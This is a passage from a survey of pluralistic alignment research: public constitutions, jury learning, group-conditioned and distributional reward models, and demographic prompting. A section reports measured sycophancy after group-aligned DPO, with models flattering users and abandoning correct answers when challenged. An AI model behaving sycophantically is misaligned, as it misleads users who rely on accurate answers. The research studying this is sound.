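A model can score higher on the constitution without its opinions moving towards the public's, because many of the clauses are about general quality, such as choosing the response that is "as smart as possible", the most creative, the most worthwhile or the easiest to understand. A base Llama model could improve on all of these by learning to answer questions clearly. Ordinary training on the full pool, with no correction for demographics, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.44, nearly six times as much as Soft Panel then added.

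The constitution also leaves out most of what Americans disagree about, including abortion, immigration and guns. Participants voted on a statement that put the common good above individual rights, and on another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were left out because neither had the support of both opinion groups. The consensus score was designed to remove such statements, so the constitution is a poor test of whether a skewed rater pool has affected a model's views on contested questions.

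Sana, Wu and Wells did not measure those views with a survey or report a capability benchmark. Huang and colleagues did both when they trained a model on the constitution itself. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model chooses between two answers to a potentially harmful prompt according to a written principle, and its choices serve as preference feedback. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback that taught both models to be helpful.

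| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, human comparisons (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, human comparisons (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The capability scores were almost identical. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, but slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness. Its lead of 22 points on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call the difference only just significant.

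The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark, including age, race and disability. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution explicitly mentions and Anthropic's does not. This comparison is better controlled than the one between rater panels, because only the constitution differed. But it covers just one constitution of each kind, so it doesn't show that ordinary Americans generally write less biased rules than developers do.

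On OpinionQA, the public model's match with US opinion was 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, so it did not move toward conservatives or liberals relative to the other groups. Huang and colleagues think the match was lower because the model declined to answer more often. The public had asked for impartiality, and a model that declines to give an opinion does not match any group of survey respondents.

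The model was more willing than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution to take a position on facts, and less willing to take one on politics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. These are selected examples, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow each principle in their constitution.

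The OpinionQA result shows why a test based on the constitution cannot replace a survey. Americans helped write rules for a chatbot, and the model trained on those rules matched American opinion less closely than before. If the people on a rater panel want impartial answers too, a model could learn their preferences accurately and still move further from their opinions.

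## Choosing a jury of modelled raters: jury learning

Jury learning, the original form of jury-style aggregation, lets a developer choose the panel of raters after training, whereas a developer who trains on a panel of real raters has to retrain the model to change the panel. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would judge a new text. The developer then picks a jury of these modelled raters, and their predicted votes decide the result.

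The method was built for classifying text. In the dataset, 17,280 raters scored the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five raters per comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier learns only the combined label for each comment, so a developer cannot see who disagreed or decide later to give those people more weight.

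### From predicted votes to a verdict

The model works much like a film recommender, which predicts what someone will like from their past ratings and the tastes of similar people. Other viewers have usually rated a film already, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the prediction has to rely on the text. Gordon and colleagues therefore combined a recommender system with BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. BERTweet turns the comment into a list of numbers. The system also learns a list of numbers for each rater and for each group, such as women or conservatives. Another network combines these lists to predict the rating one person would give.

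Reaching a verdict takes four steps:

1. The developer allots seats on a jury, usually 12, to named groups. A seat can also require a combination of attributes, such as a Black woman, or go to one particular rater.
2. The system fills each seat with a random rater who fits the description.
3. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages.

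Suppose the developer uses this method on the pool of 100 raters and gives six seats to group A and six to group B. If the model predicts everyone correctly, the jury will cast an average of 6 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.4 of its 12 votes for X, or 45%, the same share as in the population. Allocating seats in proportion to the population therefore has the same effect as post-stratification weights, but the developer can change the allocation at any time without retraining.

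One jury could still be unrepresentative by chance. Of all possible juries with six members from each group, 21% would have a majority for X, 27% would tie and 52% would have a majority for Y. The median jury gives X five votes, so Y wins. Taking the median also limits the damage if the model badly mispredicts a few jurors, but not if it makes the same mistake about nearly everyone, for example by missing sarcasm.

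Gordon and colleagues also let the developer ask how different the jury would have to be to reach the opposite verdict. They call the answer a counterfactual jury. If the current jury finds a comment non-toxic, the system solves

$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1$$

where $p_k$ is the number of seats group $k$ has now, $p_k^*$ is the number it would have on the new jury, and $s_k$ is its predicted rating. The seats must be whole numbers. In the example of the 100 raters, X needs more than six expected votes to win. Seven seats for A and five for B would give it 5.9, and eight for A and four for B would give it 6.4. Moving two seats from B to A is therefore enough to reverse the verdict.

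### The juries that moderators chose

To find out what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly from the chat platform Discord. They showed each moderator sample comments and asked them to allot 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. They analysed 16 of the juries, excluding two because the moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

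Non-White members held about nine of the 12 seats on these juries, 2.9 times as many as if the seats had followed the dataset's proportions. Non-binary people's share of the seats was 31.5 times their share of the dataset. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive. Pairs of raters disagreed on them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

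The choice of jurors may not explain all of these changes, because the comparison also involved two different models. A better control would use the same jury model with a jury that matches the dataset's proportions. If that jury's verdicts also differed from the standard classifier's on many comments, the moderators' choices would explain less of the 13.6%.

Gordon and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions were from people's actual ratings, in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

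| What the model predicted | Error, standard classifier | Error, jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings across the test set | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Individual ratings by jurors the moderators asked for | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Average rating by ten people | 0.41 | 0.27 |

A standard classifier makes one prediction per comment, so it cannot match both ratings when two people disagree. Jury learning models individual raters, so it was almost guaranteed to predict their ratings somewhat better. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier did worst. Jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

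The result for average ratings is more surprising, because the standard classifier was trained to predict an aggregate label. But the jury model had the advantage of knowing which ten people had rated each comment, so it could allow for raters who were unusually strict or lenient. With thousands of raters per comment, these differences would mostly cancel out and the advantage would probably shrink.

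These are historical results from toxicity classification. The experiment measured quality as prediction error and did not involve a chatbot, so it could not show whether the opinions in a language model's answers would shift.

### Why the jurors are individuals

Predicting a single opinion for each group and having all its jurors vote that way would be simpler, but it would assume that each person holds their group's typical opinion, which is an example of the ecological fallacy. In the two-group example, all six jurors from A would vote for X and all six from B for Y. The vote would be tied because the method ignores the 30% of A who prefer Y and the 20% of B who prefer X.

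To measure how much individual information helps, Gordon and colleagues trained a version of the model with each rater's groups but not the rater's identity. Its error was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full model and 0.90 for the standard classifier. Group information alone therefore provided less than a third of the full model's improvement over the standard classifier.

Once a model has learned from a person's own ratings, group labels may add almost nothing. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on part of the same toxicity dataset, with a separate output for each of 5,002 raters. Adding layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation brought no significant improvement. For women, the F1 score was 62.23 without the gender layers, 62.25 with them, and 62.41 when the researchers assigned people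 to gender groups at random.

Gordon and colleagues showed that individual ratings add a lot to group labels, which is compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that group labels add little to individual ratings. However, Orlikowski and colleagues used a different type of model and did not test combinations such as young women. Jury learning still needs group labels because the developer uses them to allot seats.

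If group B had only six raters and received six seats, the same six people would sit on all 100 juries, and the verdicts would look stable only because the draw could not replace anyone. The software therefore rejects groups that are too small for repeated sampling. The rarest groups can also lose their seats. In the moderator study, the researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the seat descriptions because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of attributes.

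Predictions for a juror who has rated few comments may also make that juror seem more typical than they are, as with partial pooling. Orlikowski and colleagues had only 23 non-binary raters, and their models' scores for this group varied too much between test runs to show which model was best.

A later test raises more doubts about how well the method generalises. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the jury learning model with a newer text encoder and tested it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on the toxicity data, the dataset on which it had originally succeeded. One possible reason is that rater overlap between the training and test data was only 40%, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. The model cannot learn how a rater differs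 from their group if none of that rater's ratings are in the training data.

Xu and colleagues also tried filling gaps in the data by asking language models to rate texts as if they were people with particular demographics. These ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings, and the best way to mix the two depended on the dataset. This is risky for a jury because, if the language model relies on a stereotype of a small group, the juror meant to represent that group will reflect the stereotype instead.

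### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies jury learning to language models. Its jurors are personal reward models that rank whole answers instead of rating comments.

Training a separate reward model for every person would take far too much data. The proposal instead uses a small number of reward components that everyone shares, and gives each person their own weights:

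$$R_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk} V_k(y)$$

Here $V_k(y)$ is answer $y$'s score on component $k$, and $w_{nk}$ is how much rater $n$ cares about that component. Suppose the first component measures brevity and the second measures religious content. Answer X scores 1 on brevity and 2 on religious content, and answer Y scores 2 and -1. A rater with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives X a reward of 2 and Y a reward of 1.5. A rater with weights of 1 and -0.5 gives X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 2.5. The first rater therefore prefers X and the second prefers Y, although the components are the same for both. Training estimates the components and weights together from people's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

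When a user asks a question, the language model generates several possible answers. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Freedman calls this democratic filtering. It does not retrain the language model. The jury also cannot choose an answer that the model never generated, and Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with human raters.

Similar answers can also split the vote. Suppose 60% of jurors want a cautious answer and the language model writes two versions of it. If each version gets 30% of first-choice votes, a bold answer with 40% wins a plurality vote. Freedman therefore mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those jurors' next choices. One cautious version is eliminated, and the other wins with 60%.

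The last part of the proposal, jury adaptation, is meant to track changes in public values. The developer periodically asks new people to make a few comparisons, then estimates their personal weights without changing the shared components. With six components, each person has only six weights to estimate. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate someone's weights.

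A jury drawn from several rounds of recruitment will always be slightly out of date. If it contains people from the last $\omega$ rounds, and the public's values change by at most $\delta$ between rounds, the delay adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury's values and the public's, or $2\delta$ for five rounds. Using fewer rounds makes the jury more current but also smaller, so it represents the public less precisely. Errors in estimating people's weights also add to the distance.

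This bound only covers values that the original components can express. If people start to care about something none of the components measures, new jurors cannot represent it, and the developer would have to learn new components.

### What the proof of concept tested

Freedman tested parts of the proposal with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The six components were moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set these components and each century's typical weights by hand. For example, most 16th-century raters valued authority and purity highly and opposed equality. A language model wrote the candidate answers.

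The system estimated each rater's weights from their comparisons and then predicted how they would rank answers to new questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. It put 86 to 91% of answer pairs in the right order. This is close to a best case, because the simulated raters followed the same formula the system used to predict their rankings.

Freedman then drew juries of 30, either from one century or equally from all three, and compared four voting rules. Plurality picks the answer with the most first choices, Borda picks the one that beats the most other answers on average, and Copeland picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. The table shows which of the ten answers about gender equality won most often over 200 draws.

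| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The mixed jury chose the 16th century's favourite under two rules and the 20th century's under the others. Even then, the most common winner won only 55 to 67% of the draws. When jurors disagree, the outcome depends on the voting rule as well as the allocation of seats, so whoever chooses the rule also has a great deal of influence.

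Juries from different centuries chose different answers, but this result is less informative because the simulation gave them different values from the start. The test used no components learned from data and no real raters, and it did not measure the quality of the answers. It shows that the parts of the system can work together under favourable assumptions, but not that they would shift a chatbot's opinions towards those of a real public.

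### Who may set the seats

In jury learning, the developer decides who sits on the jury and can change its makeup by topic. For example, Gordon and colleagues suggest reserving six seats for women when a post mentions #MeToo. The right rule is less clear for other topics, such as abortion, where women, doctors and religious believers might all claim extra seats. Each choice could produce a different verdict.

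Which claims are reasonable depends on why the developer is consulting raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts. On the extension account, raters apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. On the evidence account, they give the developer evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks. On the authority account, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public.

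| Account | Who should sit on the jury | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
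| Authority | A random, representative sample whose decision the developer agrees to accept | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? |

InstructGPT mostly followed the extension account, so it made sense for OpenAI to favour contractors who agreed with its researchers. The same filter would undermine a jury meant to represent the public. For this reason, Coyne recommends handling different kinds of question separately instead of collecting one general preference.

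Coyne places jury learning under the authority account because it makes the choice of who decides explicit. But the moderators' juries fit his conditions poorly, because he holds that authority requires a random or representative group, and the moderators deliberately gave some groups many more seats than their share of the dataset. Ten of the 16 moderators said they had prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

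Their choice is easier to defend as a way of gathering evidence. People who are often the target of abuse may notice harms that others miss, so a developer who wants to detect those harms has reason to give them extra seats. A developer who wants to know how offensive the wider community finds a comment should instead match the jury's makeup to the community's and report the share of people who object, since a yes or no would hide how divided they are.

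Close verdicts are the easiest to manipulate. In the two-group example, a developer who wanted X to win could move two seats and then announce that a jury had decided. Coyne calls such a claim responsibility laundering, because the developer keeps control but appears to have handed responsibility to someone else. Gordon and colleagues, who also recognise the danger, recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders test alternatives and object to the exclusion of jurors, as lawyers can in US courts. This would expose some manipulation, but someone would still have to rule on the objections.

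### Whether a modelled juror can stand in for a person

On the evidence account, a modelled juror is useful if its predictions are accurate, which developers can check against real ratings. On the authority account, people have a say because of who they are, so even an accurate prediction of someone's vote does not obviously carry the same authority as the vote itself.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel about AI representatives. They recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person took part in three processes for dividing a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an AI representative interviewed them and then joined the discussion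 on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion. That figure matches their satisfaction questionnaire, but in the direct comparison of the three processes, representatives closed about 58% of the gap. Representatives closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant.

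Better predictions might not close the rest of the gap. Participants generally thought their representative had described their opinions accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. Some people seem to value taking part for its own sake. But nobody in the study discussed the budget with other humans. When asked to imagine doing so, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring a representative.

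The representatives in this study also had a better chance of satisfying people than the jurors in jury learning would, because they interviewed each participant about the topic, whereas jury learning predicts a vote from ratings of other texts. And a person can be satisfied with an inaccurate representative, such as one that argues politely for the wrong budget.

Discussion can give some representatives more influence than others, a problem that simple voting avoids. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more than those based on four other models. Jurors in jury learning don't talk to each other, so they can't gain influence by saying more.

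Modelled jurors also cannot learn from each other. After direct discussion, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when a representative spoke for them. A juror modelled on someone's old ratings would still vote as that person would have before the discussion.

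## Predicting what a named group prefers: group-conditioned reward models

Jury learning needs past ratings from every juror, but a developer may have only a group's answers to a few survey questions. A group-conditioned reward model can work with just those answers. It takes a group's name or a sample of its judgements as input and predicts how much the group would like a response. The developer can use these scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses.

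### Inferring a group's preferences from a few answers

The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each group, but this works badly with only 15 or 20 judgements per group. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead trains one small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on many groups at once. The transformer learns to infer the rest of a group's preferences from a small sample, so it can handle a new group without further training.

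The method represents each survey question and possible answer as a pair $(x, y)$. A language model converts the text into $x$, a list of numbers, and $y$ is the share of the group that chose the answer. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training group at random.
2. Split its questions at random into examples and test questions, varying the number of examples.
3. Give the transformer $x$ and $y$ for the examples, but only $x$ for the test questions.
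4. Adjust the transformer to predict the missing values of $y$ more accurately.

If a group has $n$ pairs and the first $m$ are examples, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}\big)\right]$$

where $g$ is the group and $\theta$ stands for the transformer's parameters. The order of the examples has no effect on the prediction. Suppose that training groups in favour of stricter gun laws also worry more about climate change. The transformer can then use a new group's answers about guns to predict its answers about the climate.

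Zhao, Dang and Grover tested this method on 22 US groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained on 40, 60 or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, with 15 or 20 examples from each new group. On average, its match with the groups' real answers was 7.1% higher than the next best method's for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. The main alternative, a whole language model fine-tuned to make the same kind of inference, took about 4.7 times as long to train.

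The new method also did better than naming the group in a prompt, even with the best of three wordings. On the US data, adding the group's sample answers to the prompt produced a worse match than giving the language model no information about the group. Only methods that trained on the sample answers benefited from them.

The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair because the transformer was tested on new groups but had been trained on other groups' answers to the same questions. It could have learned the usual American answer to each question, which alone would bring its predictions close to the answers of most US groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that all the US groups were closer to the overall public than any language model was. Comparing the predictions with the training groups' average answers would show how much the new group's examples added. Zhao, Dang and Grover show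 the predictions adapting to six groups on a question about climate change, but this is a selected example.

They also tested the method on individuals, using 100 people from each of 15 surveys. Given 12 of a person's answers, it predicted the other 18 more accurately than a language model prompted with the person's income, religion, age and other attributes. This held for all 15 survey topics.

All these tests used multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not use the predictions to train a chatbot, so the experiments don't show whether doing so would shift the opinions in its written answers or affect their quality. Zhao, Dang and Grover warn that matching a group's preferences could make a model less helpful or more harmful, and they leave studying this risk to future work.

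### Whose opinions ordinary reward models favour

Ordinary reward models don't take a group as input, but they still score some opinions higher than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* examined seven public reward models by giving them survey questions with each possible answer in turn. It converted the scores into probabilities with

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

where $r(q,c)$ is the score for answer $c$ to question $q$. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper then compared the probabilities with the answers of real people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

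The match depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. Some of this range may come from how far apart a model's scores are, not which opinions they favour. If one reward model scores X 1 point above Y and another scores it 5 points above, both prefer X, but the formula gives X 73% in the first case and 99% in the second. When the public is divided, 73% will usually be the closer match.

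The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. The paper ranked the OpinionQA groups by how well each reward model matched them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship.

The best-matched groups included people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below 30,000 dollars also ranked well, whereas text-davinci-003 had matched the richest group best. The reward models don't necessarily favour poorer people's opinions, though. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, point out that spread-out predictions tend to score better against groups whose answers are also spread out. If poorer respondents were more divided,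 a reward model with small gaps between its scores would match them better whichever answers it scored highest. Comparing only the most common answers would help to test this.

*Reward Model Perspectives* also tried three ways of naming a group in the prompt. The effects were statistically detectable but small (0.064 to 0.148), and most models matched the target groups better without the prompts. On a test of stereotypes, the prompts made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped text and one less likely. These reward models were never trained to predict what a named group would prefer, which may explain the results. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models.

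### How much a label predicts about a person

Even a perfect model of a group's preferences can often be wrong about individual members. In the example of the 100 raters, 70% of group A and 20% of group B prefer X. If the population is split equally between the groups, always guessing Y is right 55% of the time. Using the group label to guess X for people in A and Y for people in B raises this to 75%, but still gives the wrong answer for one person in four.

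Most real differences are much smaller. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, if half of women would rate an answer above some level of toxicity, about 45% of comparable men would. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing "no" for everyone is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each person's gender doesn't improve that accuracy, because "no" is at least as good a guess as "yes" for both groups.

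*Beyond Demographics* tested whether language models could find more useful patterns. Its five datasets contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings, using the same kind of architecture as current reward models. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

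For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the demographic attributes improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the number made almost no difference. For new people, neither improved predictions noticeably over the text alone. A new person's number could not have helped, but their age, gender, race and education could have if the model had learned how these affect ratings.

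The small gain for known people came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, those attributes identify her individually. The model can then learn her personal habits, but it learns little about other Asian women.

Orlikowski and colleagues had already found that group labels added nothing once their model had a person's own ratings, though they thought labels might still give a starting estimate for individuals. The later result suggests that even this help is small for general collections of texts. Orlikowski and colleagues expected labels to help more when a text is about the group itself, such as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments, but they did not test this.

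This is less of a problem for Group Preference Optimization, which predicts what share of a group chooses an answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends using demographic labels to define a population and check results for it, without assuming that everyone in a group shares a viewpoint.

### Which groups a demographic prompt helps

Occhipinti and colleagues therefore tested demographic prompts against each group's distribution of ratings. They used three of the datasets from *Beyond Demographics*, in which people had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales. They gave the same texts to 23 language models, with and without a prompt to judge as a member of a particular group. They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the five ratings with how often the group's members gave each rating.

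When the prompt named no group, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Naming a group improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models, which had no training to follow instructions. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. Larger models matched human ratings better overall but did not gain more from naming a group.

An average effect near zero can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these figures predicts the overall share of 50% perfectly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Occhipinti and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in instruction-tuned models, where naming the group improved the match for White raters and men but worsened it for Black and Asian raters and women.

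The match fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The next table compares each group's actual difference from the overall average rating with the shift the prompt caused in the instruction-tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group named in the prompt | Real difference from average | Shift caused by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| White people | -0.018 | -0.026 |
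| Black people | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian people | -0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | -0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else, but the models' ratings implied that women were noticeably more easily offended. For Black raters, the models' ratings shifted in the right direction but about 50% too far. The match with Black raters fell by 0.074, nearly as much as the ratings shifted, so even before the prompt mentioned race, the models had probably been rating comments at least as offensive as Black raters did.

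The prompts seem mostly to have raised or lowered ratings in general. On offensiveness, models whose ratings rose more lost more accuracy (correlation -0.93). On politeness, where the models' ratings had started too low, higher ratings improved the match. But only five of the 11 groups had their ratings move in the same direction as their real difference from the average. A better match after naming a group is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the group's opinions.

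Each text had only about six ratings on average, so a group's distribution for one text could come from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons by equalising the number of raters and comparing only the most common rating. They studied prompted judges, so their results do not show that a model trained on a group's actual answers would make the same mistakes.

### Side effects of training on a group's opinions

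Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained models on survey answers from 13 US groups and measured the opinion shift and other changes in the models. This is close to the direct test that Ali and colleagues' experiment lacked, although the training data were survey answers instead of ratings of chatbot answers.

The groups were defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. The researchers rewrote OpinionQA questions as things a user might say to a chatbot and generated replies that argued for each survey option. For each group, they treated a reply supporting its most common answer as preferred and one supporting another answer as rejected. This removed disagreement within each group, because if 70% of a group chose X, every pair for that question favoured X, just as it would if the group were unanimous.

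They adapted four language models to each group in three ways: naming the group in a prompt, training the model to imitate the preferred replies, and training it with DPO. This produced 156 versions, which they tested on 265 new survey questions. The next table shows how often a model favoured its own group's most common answer and how often it favoured another group's, on questions where those answers differed.

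| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Imitation | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO moved the models towards the intended group's opinions on questions absent from the training data, while the prompt barely did. Even the DPO models chose a different answer from the group's most of the time. The comparison favours DPO because it used between 13,500 and 28,170 preference pairs per group, while the prompt contained only a label.

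DPO improved the models' overall match with every group, but not equally. The original models matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. They also matched men better than women, but the match with women improved about three times as much and ended higher. Gaps by marital status, education and income also widened, though the choice of test questions could explain the changes for education and income. Unequal gains do not by themselves show unfair treatment, because groups may differ in how far their opinions are from the original model's answers and in how easily the model learns those opinions.

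To look for side effects, the researchers measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They used two kinds of test:

- **Personal disputes.** The models answered 200 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Another language model rated how much each reply affirmed the author, accepted the author's account and avoided a direct judgement.
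- **Factual questions.** The users' messages suggested wrong answers, cast doubt on right ones or asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell and how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues compared each version with its original model. The factual questions contained no demographic information, and the researchers chose Reddit posts that revealed little about the poster's group. The trained versions received no group label during testing, so they were not reacting to a group named in the conversation.

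After DPO, all four models trained on Republicans' opinions affirmed the Reddit authors less, and three of the four trained on Democrats' opinions affirmed them more. But the Democratic models also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged and were less willing to accept the authors' accounts of their disputes, so they became more sycophantic in some ways and less in others.

Some of these changes may themselves be shifts in opinion. A model that has learned a group's views about family duties may judge a family quarrel differently, even if it is no more eager to please. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat every change in the Reddit scores as harmful. Giving up a correct answer under pressure is more clearly a loss of quality, but these tests do not show whether the models became better or worse at ordinary tasks.

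A single sycophancy score would have hidden many of the changes, because increases on some measures cancelled decreases on others. Nine of the 52 DPO models would have looked unchanged overall, although at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation in each. Imitation had larger side effects than DPO and improved the match with group opinions less. It made all 52 models more direct, by more than one point on a five-point scale.

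The researchers trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could come from random variation in training. That explanation is less likely for the political and gender gaps, which appeared in all four language models. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues suggest also training on randomly formed groups of respondents to help show whether the side effects depend on the demographic label or on other properties of the data, such as how much the respondents disagree.

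### Whether a group's answers fit together

A model can closely match a group's average answer to each question and still give the wrong picture of its opinions. Suppose conservatives average 0.54 and liberals 0.50 on both the importance of religion and respect for authority. A model that gets religion right but swaps the two figures for authority is off by at most 0.04. Yet in its answers, the more religious group has less respect for authority, the opposite of the real pattern.

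Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used the World Values Survey to compare two ways of adapting the small language model Phi-3 to ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. One method named the group in the prompt. The other, OpinionGPT, used a version of the model for each group, fine-tuned on Reddit posts by its members. On individual questions, OpinionGPT matched eight of the ten groups better than prompting did.

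They then took each group's average answer to 175 questions. For every pair of questions, they calculated whether groups with higher averages on one also had higher averages on the other. The table shows how closely these relationships in each model's answers correlated with those in the human answers, both for the individual questions and after combining them into 12 topics.

| Source of answers | Individual questions | Topics |
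|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | -0.018 |
| Group named in prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Random halves of the human survey | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Neither method came close to the human pattern, and OpinionGPT did worse than prompting here, although it matched individual questions better. OpinionGPT uses a separately trained version for each group, which may let its errors differ from group to group, while prompting uses the same model for all groups. However, prompting often gave nearly the same answer every time, which hid disagreement within the group.

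The test used only one small language model, and each relationship between two questions was calculated from ten group averages. It also measured how opinions vary between groups, so it does not show whether a model could reproduce one person's combination of views. Group Preference Optimization depends on relationships between answers to infer a group's untested opinions. It learns from all its training groups together, which might better preserve the relationships found in people's answers, but Williams and colleagues did not test such a model.

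## Learning the spread of judgements: distributional reward models

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters does not make a model's answers match the population's opinions. In the two-group example, correct weighting gives X its true support of 45% and a reward gap of -0.20, but a language model trained on that reward will produce X only about 12% of the time.

The mismatch arises in the last stage of training, where a small penalty $\beta$ magnifies the gap between the scores. If the starting model gives X and Y equally often, the odds of X over Y become

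$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)} = e^{(r(X)-r(Y))/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 10. The odds are then 0.134 to 1, and the probability of X is 0.134/1.134, or 12%.

| $\beta$ | Probability of X |
|---|---|
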